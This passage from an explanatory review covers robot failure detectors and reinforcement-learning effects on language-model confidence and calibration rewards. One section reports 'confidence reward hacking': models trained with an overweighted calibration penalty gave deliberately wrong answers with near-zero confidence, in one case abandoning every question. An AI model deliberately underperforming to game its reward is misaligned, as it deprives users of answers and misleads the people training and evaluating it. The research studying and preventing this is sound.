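| π0, LIBERO | 0.123 | 0.061 | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.15 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.24 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.169 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.25 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.220 | 0.150 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.25 |

Temporal-difference training gave better scores than SAFE in every row on seen tasks and in five of six on unseen ones. On unseen tasks, SAFE did worse than the constant forecast in four of the six rows, while the temporal-difference version did worse only for UniVLA, which succeeds so often that a constant forecast of about 91% is hard to beat. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers chose SAFE's settings to best rank failures above successes and their own method's settings to get the best Brier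 score. On OpenVLA's unseen LIBERO tasks, the temporal-difference version had a better Brier score than SAFE but a lower AUROC (0.65 against 0.69).

Another version needs only the probabilities the VLA model assigns to its possible movements, so it could work with a commercial model whose hidden states are inaccessible. Its score of 0.197 on OpenVLA's unseen LIBERO tasks was the best of all.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also used this version to choose actions. At each step, OpenVLA proposed ten movements, a simulator tried each for one step, and the robot carried out the one with the highest predicted chance of success. On three unseen tasks, the success rate rose to 55%, compared with 50% when the predictor had learned directly from outcomes. The paper gives the gain over OpenVLA alone as 13% in one place and 15% in another. Skipping the search when the predicted chance of success was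 already high avoided almost half the extra computation and lowered the success rate only slightly. Outside a simulator, the robot would need a good world model to test movements before choosing one.

All the unseen tasks used the same robot and setting as the training tasks. The predictor that was moved to a different robot, the WidowX arm, barely beat chance there, and its Brier score of 0.413 was much worse than it would have got by always forecasting 50%.

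### Changed images and instructions

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated SAFE on ordinary attempts, then tested it on attempts made under changed conditions. In simulation, each VLA model made 2,406 test attempts at LIBERO-Plus tasks, which have changed cameras, backgrounds and starting poses. The tests on a real Franka arm included new objects, clutter and different lighting.

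The researchers' own detector, SAFECAST, works like SAFE but also learns from *contrast sets*, which are repeat attempts at a task with small, deliberate changes. They put a distracting object such as a plush toy near the target, or reworded the instruction from "pick up" to "grab", then ran the VLA model again and recorded whether it succeeded. They used these extra attempts both to train the detector and to set its threshold.

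The next table gives F1 scores averaged over nine threshold settings. F1 is the harmonic mean of *precision*, the share of alarms that precede a failure, and *recall*, the share of failures preceded by an alarm.

| Test | Alarm on every attempt | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.753 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.873 |
| π0, real arm | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.541 |
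| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four tests. But on the real arm, an alarm on every attempt, which is useless to an owner, has a higher F1 score (first column) than SAFE with either model, and a higher one than SAFECAST with π0. The paper also reports an area under the curve, which rose from 0.263 to 0.381 for π0 on the real arm. That area covers only the thresholds tested, and an alarm on every attempt scores 0 on it instead of the usual 0.5, so it isn't comparable with the AUROC figures from other work.

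The contrast sets may have helped partly by supplying more failures. For π0 in simulation, the ordinary training data contained 436 successes and only 16 failures, and the contrast sets added 15 more failures. But the detector generally did worse when Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled further changes, such as coloured tabletops, dim lighting and instructions in the passive voice, than it did with distracting objects and simple rewording. A detector that trained in simulation and took its threshold from real contrast sets did better on the real arm (0.523) than one that used only the smaller real dataset (0.478). Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may still fail under changes that the contrast sets don't cover.

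### Whether the warning comes in time

An alarm is of little use once the failure has happened. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a failure as detected only if the alarm came no later than the first clear mistake. They averaged the share of failures detected over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised the alarm at the start of randomly chosen attempts would score 20%.

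With the VLA model π0.5 on LIBERO tasks, the recurrent version of SAFE scored 75.5% on seen tasks and 34.9% on unseen ones. On a real robot it scored 44.5% and 25.1%, so on unseen tasks it gave hardly more early warning than random alarms would. Podolinsky and colleagues' own detector, VLA-TuG, trains only on the part of a failed attempt before the mistake. On tasks that needed an entirely new skill, it scored 39.0% and SAFE scored 30.1%, but on the real robot's unseen tasks VLA-TuG scored only 25.8%.

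VLA-TuG's threshold has to meet two targets, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early-detection rate. If the calibration data can't support both, the method sets no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the targets. When it did set one, both targets held on seen tasks in every run. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of these runs, compared with at most 21% for methods that control only false alarms, including SAFE's.

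### Detection without recorded failures

SAFE, SAFECAST and VLA-TuG all need examples of failure, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect on a real robot. VLA-FAIL doesn't need failure examples. It combines two checks and raises an alarm when either crosses its threshold.

One check measures how far the VLA model's current hidden state lies from those it produces on its training data, allowing for how much each number in that state normally varies. The other compares successive plans, which overlap because a VLA model typically plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again. It measures how much the plans disagree where they overlap, relative to the robot's speed, and smooths the result because a single change of plan can be sensible.

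Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL with two VLA models on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts for each combination. The area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.63 for π0.5 on a task with cups to 1.00 for X-VLA on a kitchen task. The plan check did well when the robot moved jerkily, and the hidden-state check did better when the robot kept repeating a failed action. On LIBERO-Plus, VLA-FAIL averaged 0.94 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5. A competing method that samples 32 plans at every step averaged 1.00 for X-VLA but only 0.45 for π0.5. VLA-FAIL was more consistent and added only 1–2% to planning time.

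Seligmann and colleagues did not compare VLA-FAIL with SAFE on the same attempts, so there is no direct evidence of which is better. VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that stops with full confidence or ignores its instruction, because the robot's hidden states and plans may both look normal. For example, the arms that kept reaching for the alphabet soup might have passed both checks.

### Training the robot's own confidence

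*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) retrained OpenVLA so that its own action probabilities would signal failure, whereas the detectors described so far leave the robot's behaviour unchanged. OpenVLA divides each movement into seven parts and gives a probability to every option for each part. *CalVLA* defined confidence as the highest probability for each part, averaged over the seven parts. Training paired a moment from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt at the same task, each about the same fraction of the way through. It raised confidence in the successful attempt and lowered it in the failed one until the two values differed by at least 0.2.

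On 100 test attempts, the AUROC for telling failures from successes was 0.45 before training, slightly worse than chance, and averaged 0.74 over three training runs. But the success rate fell from 58% to an average of 55%, with 58, 54 and 53 successes in the three runs. Changing the probabilities can change which movement the robot picks, but Godwin didn't establish that this caused the fall.

A linear formula applied to the original model's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.64 without changing the robot's behaviour. The difference of 0.096 has a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.202, so the formula may be just as good. Godwin tested only the ranking of attempts and did not choose an alarm threshold or try any response to an alarm.

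### Continue, slow down, fall back or ask

Suppose a failed delivery costs an hour of staff time, and a request for help costs 6 minutes whether or not the robot needed it. Suppose also that help always prevents the failure. If the chance of failure is q, continuing has an expected cost of 60q minutes. Asking is cheaper when

60q > 6

so the robot should ask when its chance of failure is above 10%. In general, the threshold is the cost of asking divided by the cost of failing. If a failure could injure somebody and cost the equivalent of 6,000 minutes, the robot should ask at 0.1%.

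The same calculation can include other responses. If driving slowly takes 2 extra minutes and halves the chance of failure, its expected loss is 2 + 30q minutes. This makes it the best choice when q is between about 7% and 13%. Below that range normal driving is better, and above it asking for help is better. If nobody is free to help, the robot could leave the parcel in a locker, which loses 20 minutes. That is better than driving slowly only when q is above 60%. These figures depend on the cause of the trouble, because driving slowly helps on a slippery floor but not at a locked hatch.

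The right response also depends on how fast the trouble develops. Agia distinguishes erratic movement, which needs a quick response because the robot may hit something, from stalling, which can usually wait. Agia's system, Sentinel, combines a fast check of successive plans for erratic movement with a model that checks video of the robot for lack of progress. Together they detected over 97% of failures in tests on a different family of robot policies. Podolinsky and colleagues also predict the kind of failure, so that an owner can choose between stopping, retrying and handing over to a person. In one demonstration, their system paused a robot that was about to miss a mushroom, nudged it towards the target and let it continue. They did not measure how often such corrections work.

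All these thresholds depend on an accurate forecast. In Building B, the delivery robot predicts a 5% chance of failure, so it continues and expects to lose an average of 3 minutes per trip. Its true failure rate there is 70%, so the actual average loss is 42 minutes.

Many detectors give only an alarm, so their value depends on how common failure is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures in time and raises a false alarm on 10% of successful trips. The share of alarms that are real is then

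0.8q / [0.8q + 0.1(1 − q)]

which is the formula Podolinsky and colleagues use to interpret their two targets. The table uses the costs above and assumes that the robot asks for help at every alarm.

| Failure rate | Alarms that are real | Cost of 100 trips, never asking | Asking at alarms | Always asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 60 minutes | 76 minutes | 600 minutes |
| 5% (Building A) | 30% | 300 minutes | 141 minutes | 600 minutes |
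| 70% (Building B) | 95% | 4,200 minutes | 1,194 minutes | 600 minutes |

This detector is worth using when between about 1.4% and 33% of trips fail. Below that range, false alarms do more harm than the failures it prevents would. Above it, the robot should ask for help every time, because the detector misses too many failures. The last row is also optimistic, since it depends on the detector working as well in Building B as in Building A.

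### Caution learned from uncertain rewards

The owner in these examples chose the costs and the list of responses. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) sought a way for an agent to discover cautious behaviour without such instructions. Their agent uses an ensemble to estimate its uncertainty about rewards rather than values. It draws N reward functions from the ensemble, evaluates a policy under each, and improves the policy's average result under the k that give the worst results.

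Suppose the delivery robot reaches an unfamiliar door, and five reward functions value driving through at 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and −1.5. The average is 0.4. If asking for help is worth 0.2 under all five, an agent that maximises the average drives on. With k = 2, the agent averages only the two lowest values, so driving is worth (0.5 − 1.5)/2 = −0.5 and the agent asks for help. In a familiar corridor, all five functions would value driving at about 1, and the robot would continue under the same rule.

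The researchers tested the method on a series of tasks in which the cautious choice became less and less obvious. The agent behaved cautiously in all of them without task-specific safety information. This shows that an agent can learn caution from uncertainty about reward alone. But the method doesn't protect the agent when the networks all make the same mistake, as the five value networks did at the glass door.

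A smaller k relative to N makes the agent more cautious, which can waste staff time. In Building A, a robot that always asks for help uses 600 minutes of staff time per 100 trips, twice what its failures would take up if it never asked. Podolinsky and colleagues consider a detector impractical if it raises false alarms on more than 40% of successful attempts. Like pessimism about a new lift, too much caution can also keep the robot from learning whether it would succeed, unless somebody lets it try under supervision and records the result.

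## How rewarding correct answers changes a language model's confidence

Like the delivery robot's owner, a person who gets an answer from a chatbot must decide whether to rely on it or take the trouble to check it. The model's confidence could guide that choice, but training that makes the model more accurate can also change how confident it is.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) has become the standard way to train language models that reason step by step. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer against a known solution or a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The state is the question and the text written so far, and each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of a word.

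### Comparing answers within a group

A widely used RLVR algorithm, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), works without a critic. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the reward for answer i, std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A_i is the resulting advantage. If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

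This formula doesn't include confidence. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether the model adds "60% sure" or "99% sure", and a wrong answer gets 0 either way. Answering "I don't know" also gets 0, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 higher on average, and even a guess with no chance of being right scores no lower. If seven of eight samples are "I don't know" and the eighth is a correct guess, the guess has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38, so the model learns to guess. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

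Rewarding correct answers encourages a model to guess, but it does not directly reward stating higher confidence. Any rise in stated confidence during training must therefore have another cause.

### Three ways to read a language model's confidence

An evaluator can measure a model's confidence by reading the probabilities it assigns to its tokens, asking it to state a figure, or sampling several answers and checking how often they agree. Suppose a model is asked ten times when a bridge opened, and six of its answers give 1932. Measured by agreement, its confidence is 60%. In the same answers, the model might state 90% confidence and assign the token "1932" a probability of 99% once its reasoning has reached that year.

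In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested what the probability of a model's answer token measures. They took questions that a model had answered with near-certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task, and its answer token still had a probability close to 1. The probability mostly measured how clearly the reasoning pointed to an answer, so it was poor evidence that the answer was right.

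The readings can also differ in how well they separate correct answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. Both were badly overconfident, with ECEs of 0.37 and 0.36 respectively.

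Measuring a model's confidence by how often its answers agree requires a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) used another language model to reduce each response to a short answer, and took the share of the most common answer as the confidence. By this measure, *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered briefly. The paper argues that ordinary training tends to remove calibration errors, because a model that answers "Paris" 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time could predict text better by lowering that share. This requires the model to be able to roughly predict its answer before it starts writing. When base models reasoned step by step first, they were no longer reliably calibrated.

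### Rising confidence in Qwen3-8B

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tracked its token-based confidence on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. *Positive calibration error* (PCE), which adds up calibration error only in bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

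The paper's text gives those PCE figures for AIME 2024, but its results table lists them as averages over five mathematics benchmarks. In the table, PCE for AIME 2024 alone rose from 0.431 to 0.505, while average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. By definition PCE cannot exceed ECE, because it leaves out some of the bins, so at least one of them must have been calculated differently. The confidence figures don't fit the table either, because average confidence of 0.88 with an accuracy of 27.5% on AIME 2024 implies an ECE of at least 0.605, and the table gives 0.461.

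The evidence that confidence rose is stronger than the evidence that overconfidence rose. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 15 percentage points, to 42.5%, while confidence rose by about 10 points, so the simple difference between them would have shrunk. The remaining errors may still be harder to spot. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that a model's confidence in its wrong answers varied widely before GRPO, and that training concentrated probability on both right and wrong answers.

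### Whether the reward forces one answer path

Ma and colleagues argue that the reward itself causes the overconfidence. The expected reward for a question is the total probability of all the complete responses, including their reasoning, that end in a correct answer. According to their proposition, any policy that maximises this total puts all its probability on a single response unless training also rewards variety.

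That claim is too strong, because the proof establishes only that one of the best policies uses a single path. Any mixture of correct paths does equally well, a point acknowledged in the paper's own appendix. If paths A, B and C are all correct, a policy that always takes A has an expected reward of 1. So does a policy that takes each path a third of the time, and one that takes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove that all such mixtures earn the same expected reward, and look for the cause of concentration in the training process.

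Their explanation starts with sampling. If path A has a probability of 0.3 and path B 0.1, a group of eight answers contains A 2.4 times on average and B 0.8 times. Both earn the same advantage, but A receives it three times as often. A model stores a score for each option and computes probabilities from the exponentials of these scores. If A's score rises by 0.3 and B's by 0.1, A goes from 3 times as likely as B to about 3.7 times. The next group then contains even more of A. Once a path's probability falls to 0.01, it has only an 8% chance of appearing in a group of eight, so training rarely reinforces it.

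Lochab and colleagues checked this in a small artificial task with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability. Training concentrated probability on whichever correct output was most likely at the start. When all outputs started equally likely, chance differences in the samples determined which correct output training favored. This concentration stops when every sampled answer is correct, since all advantages are then 0, but one correct output may already dominate by then.

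Other features of training may add to the effect. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* points to three: a limit on the size of updates that favours increases in probability, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the use of the same advantage for every token in an answer. The penalty can't explain the rise in Qwen3-8B's confidence, because Ma and colleagues set it to zero. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that most updates came from problems where further training could add little to the model's chance of finding at least one solution in many attempts. These updates narrowed the model's range of answers without helping it solve new problems.

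GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cause overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* when they trained models to predict chance events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and the model samples two forecasts, 0.8 and 0.9. The higher forecast scores 0.12 more when the event happens and 0.69 less when it doesn't, so it scores about 0.13 less on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. Training then favours the higher forecast because it scores better 70% of the time.

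When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real gene-editing experiments, GRPO produced an ECE of 0.29. Without the division, the ECE was 0.04, and PPO did about as well. This is good evidence that an algorithm can cause overconfidence even when the reward favours honest forecasts. It may not explain overconfidence in mathematics, where the right answer to a question is fixed and the division only rescales all of that question's advantages. They also found no bias from the limit on updates.

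A model that always solves a problem should be certain about it, so concentration on a correct path isn't overconfidence. The harm comes when the model is equally certain on a problem it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues suggest, but did not separately test, that near-certainty carries over from training problems to similar ones, where a small change can make the familiar path wrong. This resembles a critic giving a glass door the value of an open corridor. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, add that all wrong answers earn 0 whether or not they agree with one another. A model can therefore repeat one wrong answer without any penalty for the repetition, and that answer then looks as confident as a right one.

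### Why studies disagree about calibration

Several studies found that ECE fell after training with correctness rewards. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on seven tasks. They based their confidence measure on the probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, on the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.135. Yaldiz and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on four datasets, and GRPO lowered ECE in all twelve combinations.

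Expected calibration error (ECE) can fall because accuracy rises, even if the model's confidence doesn't change. If a model is 99% confident in every answer, each percentage point of accuracy it gains lowers ECE by one point. The table compares results before and after training. Its last column adds accuracy and ECE, which gives the highest mean confidence consistent with those two figures. If the model is overconfident in every confidence bin, this sum is its actual mean confidence.

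| Model and test | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, five mathematics benchmarks | Token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 80% → 85% |
| The same model and benchmarks | Stated | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 90% → 95% |
| Xie and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, seven tasks | Label or "Yes" probability | 78.2% → 80.6% | 0.163 → 0.135 | 94% → 94% |
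| Yaldiz and colleagues: Qwen3-1.7B, CommonsenseQA | Answer-token probability | 67.5% → 73.7% | 0.299 → 0.244 | 97% → 98% |
| Damani and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (training task) | Stated | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 93% → 100% |
| The same model, six other datasets | Stated | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 93% → 100% |
| Yu and colleagues: a Llama model, HotpotQA (training task) | Agreement | 18.8% → 30.8% | 0.295 → 0.257 | 48% → 56% |
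| The same model, three other datasets | Agreement | 49.2% → 49.6% | 0.132 → 0.162 | 62% → 66% |

The clearest results come from Damani and colleagues, whose model stated almost 100% confidence on every dataset after training. On HotpotQA, its accuracy rose by 23 points, more than its confidence did, so expected calibration error (ECE) fell. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose. Yu and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in the Llama model, but ECE barely changed in the other two model families they tested. ECE does not always get worse on unfamiliar data. Yaldiz and colleagues found that it fell on two datasets the models had not trained on, but accuracy also rose on both.

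A lower ECE also didn't make it easier to pick out the wrong answers. AUROC barely changed in Xie and colleagues' study (0.806 before training, 0.809 after). In Ma and colleagues' averages, it fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence.

Xie and colleagues also tried *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce correct answers by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that favours true probabilities. It reduced ECE to 0.034 and raised AUROC to 0.879. Across the twelve cases Yaldiz and colleagues tested, average ECE was 0.182 before training, 0.133 after GRPO and 0.063 after supervised fine-tuning, though GRPO gave about 3 points more accuracy.

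Some of that difference may come from the answer format rather than the reward. In the Yaldiz study, the supervised models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first, and reasoning can by itself push the answer token's probability close to 1.

The starting model also matters. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in base models but poor calibration in versions tuned to follow instructions. Those versions had been through several kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of correctness rewards. Xie and colleagues started from a Qwen3-4B model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so their result measures the effect of adding more. Even a base model's stated confidence can be poor before any reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that one base model used only a handful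 of different confidence figures, often giving the same figure to right and wrong answers.

Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question from their models before GRPO training. Depending on the model and task, between 95% and 99.9% of the answers had an answer-token probability above 0.99, so GRPO could hardly make the models more confident. It would also have struggled to make them less confident, even with a reward that favoured doubt, because it can only reinforce answers that the model produces, and almost none of these expressed doubt.

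## How to reward a language model for accurate confidence

A model can express doubt without changing its answer if it writes a number after it. Damani and colleagues trained a model to do this with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward for each response is

R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states. The first term is the usual correctness reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score for that answer. At a stated confidence of 0.6, a right answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one −0.36. At 1.0, they earn 1 and −1.

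If p is the probability that the answer is right, the earlier result for squared error gives an expected reward of

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.20 if it states 1.0. The ordinary correctness reward averages 0.6 whatever confidence the model states.

The penalty need not lower accuracy. Under the same formula, a model that states its true chance p of being right earns an average reward of p², which rises with p. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 30%, the average rewards are 0.36 and 0.09, so the model should still give the likelier answer.

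Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the passages needed for the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Before stating its confidence, the model wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer. On the standard version of HotpotQA, RLCR gave an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.37 and 0.50 after training on correctness alone. A separate classifier that judged the correctness-trained model's answers came close (0.07 and 0.66), but it requires running a second large model.

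The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the researchers asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was still 0.09.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to questions with several plausible answers, such as medical diagnoses. Its model lists three diagnoses, each with its own confidence. The model found more of the correct diagnoses than three separate responses from an ordinary RLCR model, but its top answer was right less often (43% against 55%).

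### When a deliberate mistake earns more

The balance between the two terms matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied rewards that multiply the penalty by a constant k. A model that tries its best and states its true chance then earns an average of

p − k·p(1 − p)

With k = 3 and a 20% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.20 − 0.48 = −0.28. The model can instead get about 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence near 0, which Tan and colleagues call *confidence reward hacking*. With a tripled penalty, this raises the expected reward whenever the model's chance of being right is below two-thirds. With a doubled penalty, the threshold is one-half, and with RLCR's k = 1 hacking never raises the expected reward.

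They set three requirements for a reward that a model can't game in this way. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one.

- Higher confidence should raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one.
- Stating the true probability should give the highest expected reward.
- The expected reward of an honest model should rise with its chance of being right.

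A weaker version of these requirements also allows rewards that stay level. Tan and colleagues prove that a reward meets the weak version exactly when

f′(c)/(1 − c) = −g′(c)/c ≥ 0 for every c, and f(0) ≥ g(0)

where f′ and g′ are the rates at which the rewards change with confidence, and f(0) and g(0) are their values as confidence approaches 0. If the quantity on the left is always above 0, the reward also meets the strict version. For RLCR, it equals 2 everywhere, and both rewards are 0 at zero confidence. The tripled penalty passes the first test but fails the second, since at zero confidence a right answer earns −2 and a wrong one earns 0.

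The plain correctness reward meets only the weak version, because it stays level as confidence changes.

Damani and colleagues prove that some proper scoring rules fail however large the fixed bonus for correctness. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, a right answer given with confidence c earns 1 + ln(c), which falls without limit as c approaches 0. Tan and colleagues avoid this by using a smaller logarithmic penalty and limiting confidence to between about 0.5% and 99.5%.

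They also show how to build a safe reward from a simple exam. Suppose the exam gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so a wrong answer loses 4 points when t = 0.8. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. Now suppose the model faces the same question at every threshold t from 0 to 1, and its answer counts only where its stated confidence is above t. Any weighted average of its scores across the thresholds meets the weak requirements. Weights of 2(1 − t) give the RLCR reward.

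Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards. They tested a doubled penalty rather than a tripled one. The table shows accuracy on three of their datasets, including their version of HotpotQA with passages removed.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath-103K, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
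| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Doubled penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness with a full logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Squared-error penalty, no correctness term | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the doubled penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, because a deliberate mistake raises the expected reward only when the model would probably be wrong anyway. At the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

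The theory doesn't predict how far a model will exploit a bad reward. On DeepMath-103K, the model gave up on every question, including easy ones it could have answered about half the time. On BigMath, the doubled penalty did almost no harm, even on hard questions the model usually gets wrong. Tan and colleagues leave explaining the difference to future work.

Meeting the strict requirements doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. One reward that met them penalized confident mistakes especially heavily, subtracting about 3.6 for a wrong answer at 99% confidence, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. Models trained with it were well calibrated on BigMath but answered only 33.1% of easy DeepMath questions correctly.

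### Whether accurate confidence costs accuracy

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Ma and colleagues found larger losses and proposed Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which trains reasoning and confidence with separate signals. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (*CALIBER*, 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026), and Fan and colleagues later ran their own comparisons. The table shows each model's accuracy in the subject it was trained on.

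| Source | Model and test | Correctness reward | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | – |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, three mathematics sets | 72.9% | 72.7% | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% | 41.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, five mathematics sets | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, seven mathematics sets | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
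| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, four programming sets | 58.1% | 55.3% | 57.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, eight mathematics sets | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| Finlay and colleagues | 7-billion-parameter model, Big-Math | 78.9% | 78.6% | – |
| Finlay and colleagues | 30-billion-parameter model, Big-Math | 83.3% | 82.6% | – |

The most striking drop, 7.2 points on AIME 2024, amounts to about two problems, because the test has only 30. Over all five mathematics sets, RLCR scored 0.9 points lower than a correctness-trained model that also had to state its confidence. That model scored 60.4% when it only had to answer, so most of its lead over RLCR in that setting came from not having to give a number. Still, when Ma and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, RLCR was less accurate than correctness training on all five sets with both models.

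Fan and colleagues trained each method three times and found losses of 2.4 and 2.8 points, with most of the figures uncertain by about a point. Wang and colleagues used the same starting model and mathematics training collection, DeepScaleR, but found a small gain. The loss therefore seems to depend on training details, and in most of these comparisons it is between 0 and 3 points.

Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict in principle. They prove that, for an overconfident model, the direction of change that most improves calibration lowers accuracy. The proof compares the model's average confidence with its average accuracy on a question, and it depends on three assumptions:

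- Average confidence is higher than average accuracy.
- Right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.
- Calibration improves only through changes in confidence, with accuracy as a fixed target.

Under these assumptions, the model lowers its average confidence by producing fewer confident responses, which are also the most likely to be right.

The third assumption is the weak point, because an overconfident model can also close the gap between its average confidence and average accuracy by becoming more accurate. If the calibration error is the squared difference between these averages, including this effect removes the conflict. A right and a wrong response differ by 1 in correctness but by at most 1 in confidence, so producing more right responses raises average accuracy at least as fast as average confidence.

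RLCR also scores each response separately instead of comparing averages. At the same stated confidence q, a right answer receives 2q more reward than a wrong one, so the wrong answer never scores higher. At a confidence of 0.1, however, the difference is only 0.2, compared with 1 under the correctness reward. This smaller difference could slow learning on hard questions unless the algorithm rescales rewards within each group.

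The experiments are a better reason to separate the signals. In DCPO, the advantage for the reasoning and answer tokens depends only on correctness, while the advantage for the confidence tokens depends only on calibration. When Ma and colleagues merged the two signals, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

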